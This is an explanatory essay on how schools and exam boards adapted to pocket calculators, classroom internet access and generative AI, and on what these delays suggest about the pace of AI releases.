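# How quickly institutions adapt to disruptive cognitive tools, and what that means for AI release pacing

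## What it means for an institution to adapt to a new tool

A cognitive tool is a device or program that does part of a mental task for its user, such as arithmetic, looking things up or writing. Pocket calculators, search engines and AI chatbots are all cognitive tools. People often adopt these tools quickly, but the institutions where they work and study usually take longer because they have to write rules, train staff, rearrange work around the tool and find out whether it helps. In 1922 the sociologist William F. Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for this kind of delay, in which a society's technology changes first and its customs and institutions catch up later. The length of the delay now matters to AI policy because one argument for AI companies to release their systems more slowly is that institutions would use the extra time to adjust.

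American schools are a recent case. For *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026), the economists Campos and Singleton surveyed 1,254 school principals between December 2025 and February 2026 about generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code on request. Ninety per cent said that teachers at their school were using it by June 2025, up from about 20% two years earlier. Yet 58% said their school had no written policy on it. The paper's main text treats the 58% as current at the time of the survey, but a chart note dates it to June 2025, so policies may have lagged behind use by some months more than the figures alone suggest.

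Both numbers are rough. Principals were recalling events up to three and a half years old, and 6% of them placed their teachers' first use in or before June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 2% of the 73,239 schools contacted responded. Campos and Singleton weighted the answers to match the country's schools on income and race, and they offered randomly chosen principals money to test whether reluctant respondents would change the results. That check covered the differences between types of school but not the national totals. If principals interested in AI were more likely to respond, the true shares of schools with AI use and with a policy are probably both lower.

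### Adoption and integration

The two percentages measure different things, adoption and integration. Adoption means that people in an institution use a tool, with or without the institution's support. Integration means that the institution changes its rules, training, teaching and tests to fit the tool. A teacher who drafts a worksheet with a chatbot has adopted it, even if the school doesn't know. Integration doesn't require enthusiasm for the tool. A school that moves essay writing into supervised lessons because of chatbots has integrated them, even if its pupils end up using them less.

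Fichman and Kemerer drew a similar distinction for business computing in 1999. In a passage Swanson quotes, they defined the "assimilation gap" as the difference between organisations' patterns of acquiring a technology and of deploying it. In their setting, firms bought software and then failed to use it. The schools in the principals' survey mostly had the opposite problem, since staff were using something the school had never acquired.

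### Four lags

Integration has several parts, and they finish at different times. It helps to measure four delays separately.

The use lag runs from when a tool becomes available and affordable until most of the people concerned use it. When it ends depends on what counts as use. The principals' survey counted a whole school as using AI if a handful of its teachers did. Surveys of individual teachers give lower figures for the same period. The polling company Gallup found in spring 2025 that 32% used AI for their work at least weekly and another 28% less often. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) reports that the research organisation RAND found 53% of English, maths and science teachers using AI that spring, more than 25 points up on the year before. So by spring 2025 the use lag for American teachers had ended if occasional use counts,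 but not if use has to be weekly.

The rule lag is the time between a tool becoming available and an institution settling on an official rule about it. It is hard to measure partly because principals and teachers give different answers. About four in ten principals in the Campos and Singleton survey had a written policy, but only 19% of teachers told the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education research, that their school had an AI policy. The two surveys worded the question differently, but some of the gap is probably real, since a policy in a district's files does little for a teacher who has never seen it. A rule can also exist without settling much. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers from February and March 2026, in which 18% had received any formal guidance. Among those with formal or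 informal guidance about using AI to grade work, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged this use.

The practice lag is the time between a tool becoming available and people reorganising ordinary work, such as lessons, around it. Justin Reich, who directs a teaching research lab at MIT, and the journalist Jesse Dukes observe in the education magazine Kappan that teachers and students typically begin by using a new technology to do what they already did, and that useful new practices take planning, coaching and a lot of trial and error. For example, a teacher who uses a chatbot to produce the same worksheet as last year saves time but doesn't change the lesson. No single event marks the end of the practice lag, so anyone dating that end has to decide how much lessons must change, and in how many classrooms.

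The remaining lag is the evidence lag, the time from a tool becoming available to research good enough to show when it helps or harms. People decide what counts as good enough, and small changes in that standard move the date by years. In a November 2026 review at Stanford, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education and counted 52, mostly randomised trials, that gave strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in March. The evidence lag could be considered over if a few dozen sound trials are enough, but not if the research must show whether schoolchildren keep what they learned, because much of the work on student tools took place in colleges and none of it yet establishes long-term gains. The tools also change while researchers study them. Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026), in *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI*, warn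 that an AI tool may be obsolete within a semester, before anyone has passed on what they learned about it.

The lags can be years apart. Suppose a free writing assistant comes out in September, and by the following spring 45 of a school's 60 teachers use it, so the use lag is about seven months. After ten months the governors approve a clear rule on what pupils may hand in. But the English department keeps setting the same take-home essays for four more years, until a new head of department moves the drafting into class. The first convincing trial with pupils of the same age appears in the sixth year. A neighbouring school might have no rule for three years but rework its essay lessons in the second, because two teachers took an interest. Ranking the two schools by "speed of adaptation" would mean choosing which lag matters more. The evidence lag is the same for both, since neither school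 controls when researchers finish.

### Spending that has to come first

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions by the people who use it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that integrating such a technology takes a long time because firms get its full value only after making complementary investments. These are the other things a firm must pay for to make the technology useful, such as retrained workers, new procedures and capable managers. Electric power took a generation to transform manufacturing because factory owners had to redesign the layout of their factories.

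Much of this spending doesn't appear on balance sheets. A firm that buys computers and trains specialists to run them can list the computers as assets, but not the training. During the build-up, the firm looks less productive than it is because it is paying for assets that its accounts leave out. Later those assets raise its output, and it looks more productive than it is. The error in measured productivity dips and then climbs over time, which gives the J-curve its name.

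Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from stock market values. Schools have no share price, so nobody can repeat the calculation for them, but the mechanism applies to schools better than the method does. When a maths department spends a term rewriting its exercises, it uses teachers' time straight away, and any gain in exam results comes later.

Poor early results, however, are to be expected both from a technology that will bring benefits later and from one that never will. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility as a rival explanation for slow productivity growth. Interactive whiteboards were an example in schools. According to Kappan, wealthier schools spent enormous sums of money and time on them that could have gone to helping children, while schools that could not afford them avoided the cost. A long practice lag may therefore reflect good judgement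 as easily as slowness.

Campos and Singleton apply the idea of complementary investment to schools with a simple model. A school first decides whether to adopt AI at all. If it does, it then decides how much to spend on integration. In plain terms, its payoff is:

payoff = value of mere use + value of integration − cost of integration

The value of mere use is what a school gains without organising anything, such as quicker lesson planning. Integration mainly takes staff time, and takes less of it per school in a large district, which can write one policy for many schools. A school that does not adopt the tool gets zero value.

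A sensible school might go no further than mere use, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a chatbot saves staff time worth 10 units a year, and training everyone and rewriting the assignments would cost 6 units and bring 4 in added benefits. Integration is then worth 10 + 4 − 6 = 8, less than the 10 from mere use, so the school does better to stop at mere use. If a better chatbot raises the benefit of integration to 9 and changes nothing else, the total becomes 13, and the school should go ahead. The model assumes that integration is worth more with a better tool. Some support for this assumption comes from Campos and Singleton, who find that principals of more integrated schools more often believe AI has improved learning. But that may only mean that principals who believe in AI integrate it more.

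In the model, a school stays at mere use when the first bit of spending on each item, taken alone, returns no more than it costs. But training and a policy may each achieve little alone and still be worth the spending together, so a school that weighs them one at a time could wrongly reject both. The result also depends on whose gains and losses the school counts. The 10 units in the example go to staff. If pupils learn less because a chatbot does their homework, the school may not discover the loss until the evidence lag is over, and until then stopping at mere use will look like the right choice.

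### Tools that arrive with their users

Schools choose most of their technology. Ideally, as Reich and Dukes describe it in Kappan, a committee compares products, a few classrooms try one, the district buys it, and teachers get training and support. Few purchases go that smoothly, but at least some of the thinking and training happens before general use, and the school decides when to start. In an interview with Boryga (2025), in *How to Make Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School*, Reich said that a school making progress on reading can leave a new product alone until the school is ready for it.

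Other tools come in with the people who use them. Reich and Dukes call these "arrival technologies". One of the 35 teachers they interviewed, a social studies teacher in Oregon, returned from a two-year break in autumn 2023 and could not understand why all her students were searching with Microsoft's Bing instead of Google. They had found out that Bing gave them free access to OpenAI's GPT-4. She had no training or policy to guide her, and no colleague had warned her. AI also arrives through official channels, when a company adds it to software that a school bought years ago.

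An institution can set rules and provide training before people use a tool it has purchased, but with an arrival technology, rules and training have to follow use. Arrival technologies are also harder to study. To find out whether a tool helps, it is very useful to know when a school adopted it and which similar schools did not, and nobody knows this about a tool that pupils bring in on their phones.

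Calculators were partly an arrival technology, since they became small and cheap enough for pupils to bring from home. But Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein point out that new versions came roughly ten years apart, from the basic handheld model to the scientific and then the graphing calculator, which gave teachers time to adjust to each. Mobile phones took about a decade to become smartphones. When ChatGPT came out, nearly all pupils already had a phone or a school laptop, and it reached 100 million users in 60 days, compared with nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. Those figures are worldwide and only indirect evidence about classrooms, but the teacher surveys also suggest rapid adoption.

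A school does not have to keep a tool just because it has arrived. Schools that once allowed phones now lock them in pouches, and Reich and Dukes argue that teachers should push AI out as well if it does more harm than good.

ChatGPT's launch was close to an abrupt release, in which a developer makes a new AI capability available to everyone at once. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, with time or tests between them, perhaps starting with a small group of testers, then adding business customers and finally the public. The adaptation window is the time between a capability's first limited appearance and its cheap, general availability, and an abrupt release leaves almost none. A school can create its own window by piloting technology it buys, but it cannot do that with a tool its pupils already have at home, so the developer largely sets the pace.

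### Why schools are the measured case

Schools have left unusually good records of how they adapt to cognitive tools. The records go back to the pocket calculator, far enough to follow a tool from novelty to routine use. Large national surveys now track how schools are adapting to AI. RAND found that 18% of American principals reported any school or district guidance on AI in the 2023–24 school year. In December 2024 a federal survey, the School Pulse Panel, found that 31% of public schools had a written policy on students' use of AI and another 30% had no plans for one, as Kelley reports for the research organisation Child Trends. These results and those of the later principals' survey can't be combined into a trend because the questions differ too much, with one survey asking about guidance of any kind and another only about written rules for students.

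Exams give firmer dates because an exam board that lets candidates use calculators has to announce when the change takes effect. The end of the rule lag can then be dated from the announcement, without relying on anyone's memory.

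## How calculators entered mathematics teaching

Calculators have a fairly clear starting date because their price fell so quickly. Pocket models first appeared in Japan in 1970 and cost hundreds of dollars, but some sold for as little as $8 by 1976, according to the historian Bronwen Everill (2025) in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) reports that a basic four-function calculator cost nearly $50 in 1974. Very few classrooms had one then, but within a few years almost every American home did. It makes sense to count the lags in adaptation from 1976, when most families could afford one.

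Many children had calculators before their schools had decided what to do about them. In 1976 an administrator in the Princeton school district warned of schools "not dealing with the question because the kid has them anyway". Teachers disagreed. Some in Chicago welcomed calculators because they let pupils who were weak at arithmetic get on with science. A teacher in Cincinnati thought calculators motivated pupils but wanted to wait until junior high school, so that younger children would learn to compute first. Everill, who collected these views from the press, found much the same debate in a full page of opinion in the Californian in 1988.

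### Professional advice and exam rules in the United States

The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) supported calculators in 1974, before most schools could afford them. In 1986 it went further and said that all students should be able to use them in lessons and exams. It then asked the state school chiefs to endorse this position. Mathis (1988) reports in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* that the request led to the longest debate of the chiefs' 1988 meeting. West Virginia's superintendent thought pupils should master basic computation before using a calculator. The chiefs eventually backed the NCTM, twelve years after calculators had become cheap, but added that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills".

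The NCTM could influence schools but had no power over them. In its 1989 curriculum standards, it called for every student to have a calculator available at all times, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Recalculating the Standards of Math Instruction*, credited the standards with the spread of calculators. But teachers still controlled their own lessons. Everill writes that they kept asking for practical help on when to use calculators, what pupils should know first, and how to justify the choice to parents.

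Exams put more pressure on teachers than advice did. Connecticut brought calculators into its state test in the 1985–86 school year. The SAT, which many American colleges use in admissions, allowed them from 1994, eighteen years after the $8 calculator. In 1995 the College Board, which runs the SAT, began requiring graphing calculators in Advanced Placement (AP) calculus, a college-level course for high school students. A graphing calculator draws the graph of an equation and can solve equations numerically. Casio had released the first handheld one in 1985, ten years before the requirement.

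Letting students bring a calculator is a much smaller change than rewriting the exam around it. California State University decided to allow calculators on its maths placement test from January 1999, although some of the questions were simple arithmetic, such as multiplying 7/16 by 24. A student can get the answer, 10.5, on a calculator without knowing how to multiply a fraction. David Klein, a mathematics professor at the university, told the Los Angeles Times that allowing calculators on such a test made no sense.

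The questions in AP calculus changed too. According to *The Rise* (2019), an article by mathematics educators in The Conversation, the exam before 1995 tested almost nothing but whether students could apply the rules for finding derivatives and integrals. Afterwards many more questions tested whether they understood the ideas behind the rules. A newer question might give formulas for the rates at which water enters and leaves a tank, and ask when the tank is fullest. The calculator can find the moment when the two rates are equal, but the student has to realise that this is the moment to look for. The College Board also required teachers to use graphing calculators in the course, so they could not put off learning to use them until the exam.

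### Use in American classrooms

Calculators were rare in lessons for years after they became common in homes. Ellington cites a 1982 review by the researcher Marilyn Suydam, which reported that under 20% of elementary school teachers and under 36% of high school teachers let students use calculators in maths lessons.

The federal government asked about calculators in more detail in its 1990 national assessment, which tests samples of pupils across the country. *Calculators and Computers*, a summary from the National Center for Education Statistics, reports that teachers never asked 47% of fourth-graders (aged nine or ten) and 22% of eighth-graders (aged 13 or 14) to use a calculator in maths class. Only 3% of fourth-graders and 19% of eighth-graders could use one freely.

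Pupils' answers suggest that they used calculators more than teachers had approved. Teachers said that 34% of eighth-graders were allowed to use calculators in tests, but 68% of eighth-graders said they used one in tests or quizzes at least sometimes. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since a teacher might not count a short quiz as a test. About four in five eighth-graders used a calculator for maths problems at home at least sometimes.

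These surveys used different questions, so they can't show a trend. The best source for a trend is Horizon Research's *Instructional Resources*, which compares national teacher surveys from 1993 and 2000. For each kind of calculator, teachers reported whether a class used it at some point in the course, needed it but could not get it, or did not need it.

| Maths classes | Used it, 1993 → 2000 | Needed it but could not get it | Did not need it |
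|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–4, four-function calculator | 50% → 70% | 16% → 2% | 34% → 28% |
| Grades 5–8, four-function calculator | 72% → 82% | 11% → 1% | 17% → 16% |
| Grades 5–8, graphing calculator | 5% → 26% | 30% → 9% | 66% → 66% |
| Grades 9–12, graphing calculator | 40% → 77% | 20% → 2% | 40% → 20% |

In grades 5 to 8, the growth in calculator use almost exactly matches the fall in the share of classes that wanted calculators but could not get them. Teachers' opinions about whether they needed calculators hardly changed. Better supply also accounts for most of the growth in grades 1 to 4. In high schools, however, it explains only about half of the growth in graphing calculator use, and the share of classes whose teachers saw no need for one fell by half.

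The AP requirement arrived in the middle of this period and may have helped to change high school teachers' minds. It probably sped up a change that some teachers had already begun, since 40% of high school classes were using graphing calculators two years before it. Ellington notes that textbooks also began to include problems in the late 1990s that students could not do without graphing technology.

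Even the 2000 figures overstate how far lessons had changed, because a class that used calculators once a year counts the same as one that used them every day. For computers, Horizon Research found that more maths and science classes used them at some point in 2000 than in 1993, but that the share of lessons in which students used them had not changed.

In April 1988 Anthony Ralston, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences task force, predicted that by 2000 all students would have handheld calculators and all maths classes would have suitable computers (Rothman 1988, *Computers, Calculators in Math Urged*). He may have been nearly right about calculator ownership. But in 2000 the teachers of 28% of classes in grades 1 to 4 still saw no need for even a basic calculator, and 40% of high school maths classes did not use a computer.

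### Early permission in England

By 1978, sixteen years before the SAT did so, most of England's exam boards allowed calculators in at least some maths papers for 16-year-olds, according to *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, Foxman and Duffin's review of the research up to 1997. The government stayed out of the decision. In 1979 the education minister Rhodes Boyson told Parliament that calculators were a matter for local education authorities, schools and exam boards (Hansard, 1979).

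A few years later, a government committee of inquiry into maths teaching in England and Wales reviewed the results in *Mathematics counts* (Cockcroft, 1982). It found that the exam boards still had no common policy on calculators. Some barred them, some allowed them in certain papers and a few allowed them freely. The committee believed that only a minority of secondary schools had enough calculators for every pupil in a maths lesson. Many secondary teachers discouraged or forbade calculators, and very many primary classes never used them.

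The committee also suspected that very few secondary teachers used calculators to teach mathematics rather than to save time on sums. In one of its examples of such teaching, a teacher asks a child to enter 572 and then change the display to 502 with a single operation. A child who understands that the 7 stands for seventy will subtract 70. If the child subtracts 7 instead, the teacher knows to explain place value next.

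Cost was a small obstacle because calculators were cheap compared with other school equipment. The committee estimated that 200 calculators, enough for everyone studying maths at one time in a school of about 900 pupils, would cost £2,000 at most. Such a school spent about £150,000 equipping its rooms for science, crafts and home economics, and £10,000 equipping its maths rooms. The committee recommended that all secondary schools have enough calculators by 1985, and that exam boards assume from then on that every candidate had one.

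Allowing calculators in some exam papers gave teachers little reason to change their lessons. Boards could not fairly set questions that needed a calculator while some candidates might not have one, so pupils lost little if their teacher ignored calculators. The committee found few published materials for teachers who did want to use them, and few of the local authority maths guidelines it saw covered their use in primary schools. *From Jeffrey Report to Cockcroft Report*, a 1985 article in a teachers' journal, still complained of the "iron grip of examination syllabuses". That year the government told Parliament that it had sent out 100,000 copies of a guide to the Cockcroft report for primary schools, which drew attention to calculators among other matters.

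Teachers' beliefs about mathematics were harder to change than their equipment. Boorman's (2015) research review, *Should primary school children be 'calculator aware' or 'calculator beware'?*, describes an American study in which three one-day workshops had no effect on teachers' willingness to use calculators. In another study, teachers attended a three-hour session every month for five months. Those who already saw maths as problem solving came to accept calculators, but those who saw it as a set of rules mostly did not.

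Longer support worked better in the Calculator Aware Number project, which ran from 1986 to 1992 in 15 primary schools in England and Wales. The project gave children calculators from the age of six and did not teach them the standard written methods of arithmetic. At first the teachers struggled to invent a new curriculum and mostly used the calculators to check answers. Over the following years they came to use them for investigating numbers, and their lessons became more open-ended. But these schools had volunteered and had help from a research team, and Foxman and Duffin warn that other schools could not be expected to copy the results without similar help.

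Outside such projects little changed. An international study at the start of the 1980s found that calculators had had negligible influence on maths teaching in the 19 participating countries. Its international reports did not appear until the end of the decade, so policymakers in the 1980s lacked the best evidence of how little had happened. In 1992 the mathematics educator John Costello wrote in an article called "A Failed Revolution" that "calculators have made remarkably little impact on school mathematics". Foxman and Duffin take this to mean that the revolution had not happened, rather than that it had gone badly. In 1997, nearly twenty years after most boards had begun to allow calculators, they still found little sign of a planned place for calculators even in secondary schools, where most pupils could easily get one.

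### Rules that went into reverse

In England, the authorities had withdrawn calculators from some papers in national tests and exams by 1997. In November 2012 the education minister Elizabeth Truss announced a ban on calculators in the maths tests for 11-year-olds, starting in 2014. BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* reports that she said reaching for a calculator made children worse at arithmetic. According to Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests*, one of the three tests had allowed calculators until then. Schools had been advised to introduce calculators at the age of seven, but the 2013 national curriculum delayed this until near the end of primary school, when children had a secure grasp of written and mental arithmetic.

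The government justified the ban partly with an international comparison. In 2007, 98% of ten-year-olds in England were allowed to use calculators in maths lessons, against an average of 46% across the countries in the study. Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* (2012) traced and confirmed the figure, but it was based on whether teachers said they permitted calculators, not on how often pupils used them. Foxman and Duffin had pointed out fifteen years earlier that English primary teachers were reluctant to use calculators even when the rules allowed it. The high rate of permission was therefore weak evidence that children depended on calculators.

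Teachers probably noticed the ban more than the earlier permission. In *Why we need to fall back in love with calculators at primary* (2017), a university lecturer wrote in the education magazine Tes that English primary schools were using calculators far less often, and blamed pressure for test results. This is one person's impression, with no survey behind it, but the reason is plausible. A school can safely ignore calculators when the test merely allows them, but it takes a risk if it spends lesson time on calculators that pupils can't use in the test.

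Exams for older pupils went the other way. The newer version of the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16, allows calculators in two of its three maths papers, according to Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*. Children in England therefore learn arithmetic first and use the calculator later. The primary ban still counts as integration, and it came 38 years after the $8 calculator. Academics from Oxford, Cambridge and King's College London criticised it as a retreat when it took effect.

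American rules have moved in both directions as well. The College Board added a no-calculator section to the SAT in 2016, 22 years after first allowing calculators, and dropped it when the test became digital. Its current *SAT Calculator Policy* lets students use a calculator throughout the maths part, either their own or one built into the testing software. The NCTM also shifted its emphasis. *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* (Cavanagh, 2005) reports that, after years of criticism, the NCTM issued a statement stressing a balance between calculators and paper-and-pencil work. Its president called this a clarification and said that the policy had not changed. Martha Schwartz, who co-founded a group that campaigned for basic skills, called it a political statement.

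These reversals make it hard to say when the rule lag ended. For the SAT, it ended in 1994 if a rule counts as settled when an exam board first announces it, but it may not have ended yet if the rule also has to last.

### A calculator that stays the same

Texas Instruments introduced the TI-84 Plus, a graphing calculator, in 2004, and American students still use it widely, although phones and free websites can do far more. According to The Conversation, graphing calculators cost $80 to $150 in 2019, and sales rose in 2015 and 2016, when free graphing apps were already available. Commentators have often found this puzzling.

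Everill's explanation is that teachers did not want calculators to improve as fast as computers did. Texas Instruments entered the graphing calculator market after Hewlett-Packard and Casio, so it built relationships with teachers and textbook companies and helped to produce lessons and training. Drawing on Keith Houston's history of the calculator, *Empire of the Sum*, Everill writes that the company learned of this preference. Teachers held it partly because they would have had to keep adapting their lessons, and partly because the long argument over basic skills had convinced many of them that students should still do some of the mathematics themselves.

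Frequent changes to a calculator add to a teacher's workload. Suppose it takes 60 hours to learn a new calculator and rewrite a year's lessons around it. If the calculator stays the same for ten years, that averages 6 hours a year. If its abilities change every two years, and each change makes half the work out of date, the teacher spends another 30 hours on each of four occasions, and the average rises to 18 hours a year. The same reasoning applies to textbook publishers and teacher trainers. The complementary investments that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe are more worthwhile when a tool stays the same, because they keep their value for longer.

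Exam boards have an extra reason to want calculators with fixed abilities, since they need to know what a candidate's calculator can do before they can write a fair question. College Board's *AP Calculus Use of Graphing Calculators* lists four things that a calculator for the exam should be able to do: plot a graph in any chosen window, solve an equation numerically, calculate a derivative numerically and calculate a definite integral numerically. College Board says it takes care not to write questions that favour students with more advanced models. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance mathematicians, similarly barred programmable calculators when it first let candidates use calculators in 1982, according to its *Significant Moments in the History of Calculators on CAS Exams*.

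According to Texas Instruments, the College Board announced in May 2025 that from that August the SAT would no longer allow calculators with a computer algebra system (CAS), which works with symbols as well as numbers. Given x² − 5x + 6, a CAS calculator can return (x − 2)(x − 3), so a question that asks students to factor the expression no longer tests whether they can. Texas Instruments had to warn customers that some of its packaging was out of date. The College Board describes the rule as a clarification of existing policy, prompted partly by the growing availability of the technology. It still allows CAS calculators in AP calculus, where it says they don't cause the same problem. One reason is probably that students can't use any calculator on parts of that exam.

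The TI-84 Plus has changed somewhat more since 2004 than Everill suggests. The approved list in College Board's *AP Exams Calculator Policy* includes several later versions, one of which runs Python programs. In April 2026 Texas Instruments released the TI-84 Evo, which has a larger display and a processor about three times as fast as its predecessor's. The Evo has no Wi-Fi, and Gadget Review's *Texas Instruments Launches Distraction-Free TI-84 Evo Calculator* (2026) reports that the company markets this as an advantage. The hardware has improved, but the calculators still cannot connect to the outside world, which is the restriction that matters most to exam boards.

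Under this arrangement, families pay for a device that a free app could replace. Everill calls the result "path-dependent inefficiency", because earlier choices have locked schools into a technology that nobody would choose if they were starting again. The SAT's built-in calculator may reduce this dependence, since students no longer have to bring their own. It keeps the useful part of the arrangement, because the College Board controls the software and can decide when its abilities change.

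### Everill's case against the comparison with AI

People who want AI in classrooms often point to calculators. They argue that critics once feared calculators would ruin children's arithmetic, but schools adopted them anyway and the fears proved groundless, so today's worries about AI will pass too. Everill quotes a Scientific American article that makes this argument and adds that "History supports this view".

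Everill thinks calculators look like a natural fit for schools because we see only the version that survived decades of argument. Everill draws on the economist Dominique Foray, who holds that a technology wins through a series of choices, some of them accidental, and only afterwards looks as if it had been the fittest from the start. For calculators, the influences included a political fight over basic skills, in which Republicans and Democrats tended to take opposite sides, and one company's decision to design for teachers. Under slightly different conditions, schools might have ended up with a different device or with none.

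American schools did not adopt calculators quickly, which weakens the comforting version of this history. Most teachers kept them out of lessons through the 1980s, and much of the growth came only in the 1990s, after teachers, publishers and exam boards had spent years working out where calculators belonged. Research has mostly found that using calculators in lessons did not harm pupils' arithmetic, but schools introduced them slowly and cautiously, so this history can't show what would have happened if every class had started using them in 1977.

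Everill also argues that AI is a different kind of tool because it keeps changing and companies are pushing it into homework with products that offer to do the work for the child. Everill writes that the calculator debate set basic skills against more advanced thinking, while the AI debate is about using technology "to get around thinking" altogether. That contrast is too sharp, because people said much the same about calculators at the time. One submission to the Cockcroft committee demanded that pupils learn maths by "using one's loaf and not a calculator", and in surveys that Foxman and Duffin reviewed, a significant number of pupils and teachers regarded calculators as cheating.

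The Cockcroft committee observed that a calculator is no use until somebody has decided which operation to carry out. One question from the mathematics test in England that used to allow calculators asked how much money a pupil collected by selling 23 tickets at £2.75 each. A child with a calculator still has to work out that the problem calls for multiplication. Teachers could therefore allow calculators and still test whether pupils understood the problem, which made the eventual compromise possible. A child with a chatbot can type in or photograph the whole question and copy down the answer, so teachers have to find some other part of the task to keep for the pupil, or keep the chatbot out of the room.

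## How schools connected to the internet and learned to teach with it

Pupils could bring their own calculators to school, but in the 1990s a classroom had internet access only if the school paid for a connection, ran cables and had computers to plug in. Schools therefore decided when to start. From 1994, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the statistics agency of the US Department of Education, surveyed a national sample of public schools about their internet access every year except 2004. The figures below come from NCES's *Public schools and instructional rooms with internet access, by selected school characteristics*.

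| Year | Schools online | Instructional rooms online | Rooms online in the poorest schools | Students per online computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 35% | 3% | 2% | – |
| 1996 | 65% | 14% | 5% | – |
| 1998 | 89% | 51% | 38% | 12.1 |
| 1999 | 95% | 64% | 38% | 9.1 |
| 2000 | 98% | 77% | 60% | 6.6 |
| 2001 | 99% | 87% | 79% | 5.4 |
| 2005 | nearly 100% | 94% | 91% | 3.8 |

The poorest schools are those where at least three-quarters of pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Instructional rooms included classrooms, computer labs and libraries, and a room counted as connected if it had even one computer online. In 2000, when 77% of rooms were connected, a class of 26 would have shared about four online computers if schools had spread them evenly. Many early connections were also slow. About three-quarters of connected schools used dial-up lines in 1996, whereas 97% had broadband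 by 2005.

### The national goal and the E-rate

In 1994 the federal government committed to helping every school and classroom connect to the internet by 2000, according to NCES's *Internet Access in Public Schools and Classrooms* (1999). About 98% of schools were connected by then, but a much smaller share of classrooms were, and 6% of classrooms were still offline in 2005.

The main federal help was the E-rate, or education rate, which Congress created in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It gave schools and libraries discounts on telecommunications services, internet access and internal wiring. Poorer areas got larger discounts, up to 90%, and rural applicants could get up to a further 10%. By the end of February 2001 the programme had committed $5.8 billion, according to NCES's *Internet Access in U.S. Public Schools and Classrooms*. The E-rate did not pay for computers or teacher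 training. Times Higher Education's *Moral take on tots and technology* puts American public schools' spending on computer hardware, software and infrastructure at $5.5 billion in 1999 alone.

It is hard to tell how much of the growth the E-rate caused. Schools could not draw on the money until 1998, and 78% were already online by autumn 1997. The discount probably mattered more for wiring individual rooms, since only 27% of those were online then. In the poorest schools, which got the biggest discounts, the share of rooms online stayed at 38% from 1998 to 1999, while in the best-off schools it rose from 57% to 73%. The poorest schools then reached 60% in 2000 and 79% in 2001. The timing fits a discount that took a year or two to turn into working cables. But there was no comparison group of schools without the discount, and NCES suggested only that the money may have helped.

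### Filters and signed contracts

Once pupils could go online, many schools wrote an acceptable-use policy, which lists what pupils may and may not do on the school's network, and asked families to sign it. These local policies came before any federal rules. The NCES survey of autumn 2000 already covered how schools kept pupils away from unsuitable material.

Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act in December 2000. From 1 July 2001, a school could get E-rate discounts only if it certified that it was enforcing an internet safety policy that included software to filter or block websites. Schools that used the discount only for telecommunications services were exempt. Wells and Lewis (2006) report in *Internet Access in U.S. Public Schools and Classrooms* that by 2005 nearly every connected school controlled in some way what students could see online. Of these schools, 99% used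 blocking or filtering software, 79% had a contract for parents to sign and 76% had one for students.

The federal rule took seven years to arrive, counting from 1994, and by then almost every school was online. Compliance was nearly universal within another four years. Schools had a strong reason to comply because they would otherwise lose the discount, much as a change in exam rules for calculators penalized schools that did nothing.

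However, the law dealt only with material that children should not see, and left teachers to work out how to use the rest of the web in lessons. A filter can block pornography, but it will let through a respectable-looking page from a lobbying group that hides who pays for it.

### What teachers did with the connection

Computers had been in classrooms for about fifteen years when the internet arrived, and few teachers had built lessons around them. Larry Cuban, a Stanford historian of education and former teacher and school superintendent, wrote in Education Week (1996) that a small group of teachers used computers seriously, while a large majority used them casually or not at all. School administrators, by contrast, had computerised most of their own routine work.

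Cuban wanted to know whether teachers would use computers more when computers were plentiful. Starting in 1998, he and a team of Stanford graduate students spent two years observing, interviewing and surveying teachers and students between San Jose and San Francisco, as Metroactive reported in 2002. He chose Silicon Valley because equipment and enthusiasm were abundant there, so if access alone could change teaching, it should have done so in these schools.

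Access to computers mostly didn't change how teachers taught. *High Access and Low Use of Technologies in High School Classrooms* (Cuban, Kirkpatrick and Peck, 2001) found that computer use in class was uneven and intermittent at two Silicon Valley high schools, and that teachers who did use computers generally kept to their old ways of teaching. In *Oversold and Underused*, his book on the wider project, Cuban found that both students and teachers used computers much more at home than in class, so fear of technology did not explain the low use at school. Teachers already had complicated working days, and the experts they listened to kept contradicting one another. In Education Week (1999), Cuban recalled that business leaders in the early 1980s had urged high schools to make students "computer literate", which then meant teaching them to program in BASIC. A teacher who followed that advice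 would have had to start again by the time the web appeared.

These were a few schools in one unusual region, and "high access" is a generous description by later standards. In the two classrooms the researchers followed most closely, the teacher had one computer and used it mainly to prepare lessons. It is hard to reorganise a lesson for thirty students around one machine. Some of what Cuban observed may therefore have resulted from a shortage of equipment, which schools later reduced.

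National figures from the same period are a little higher but don't contradict him. Wells and Lewis cite a 1999 federal survey in which about half of public school teachers said they used computers or the internet to teach in class or assigned work involving online research. Only a third felt well prepared to do so. In October 2002, Education Week reported that 99% of schools were online and quoted John Bailey, who ran the Department of Education's technology office, as saying that the connections would make a difference only if teachers were trained.

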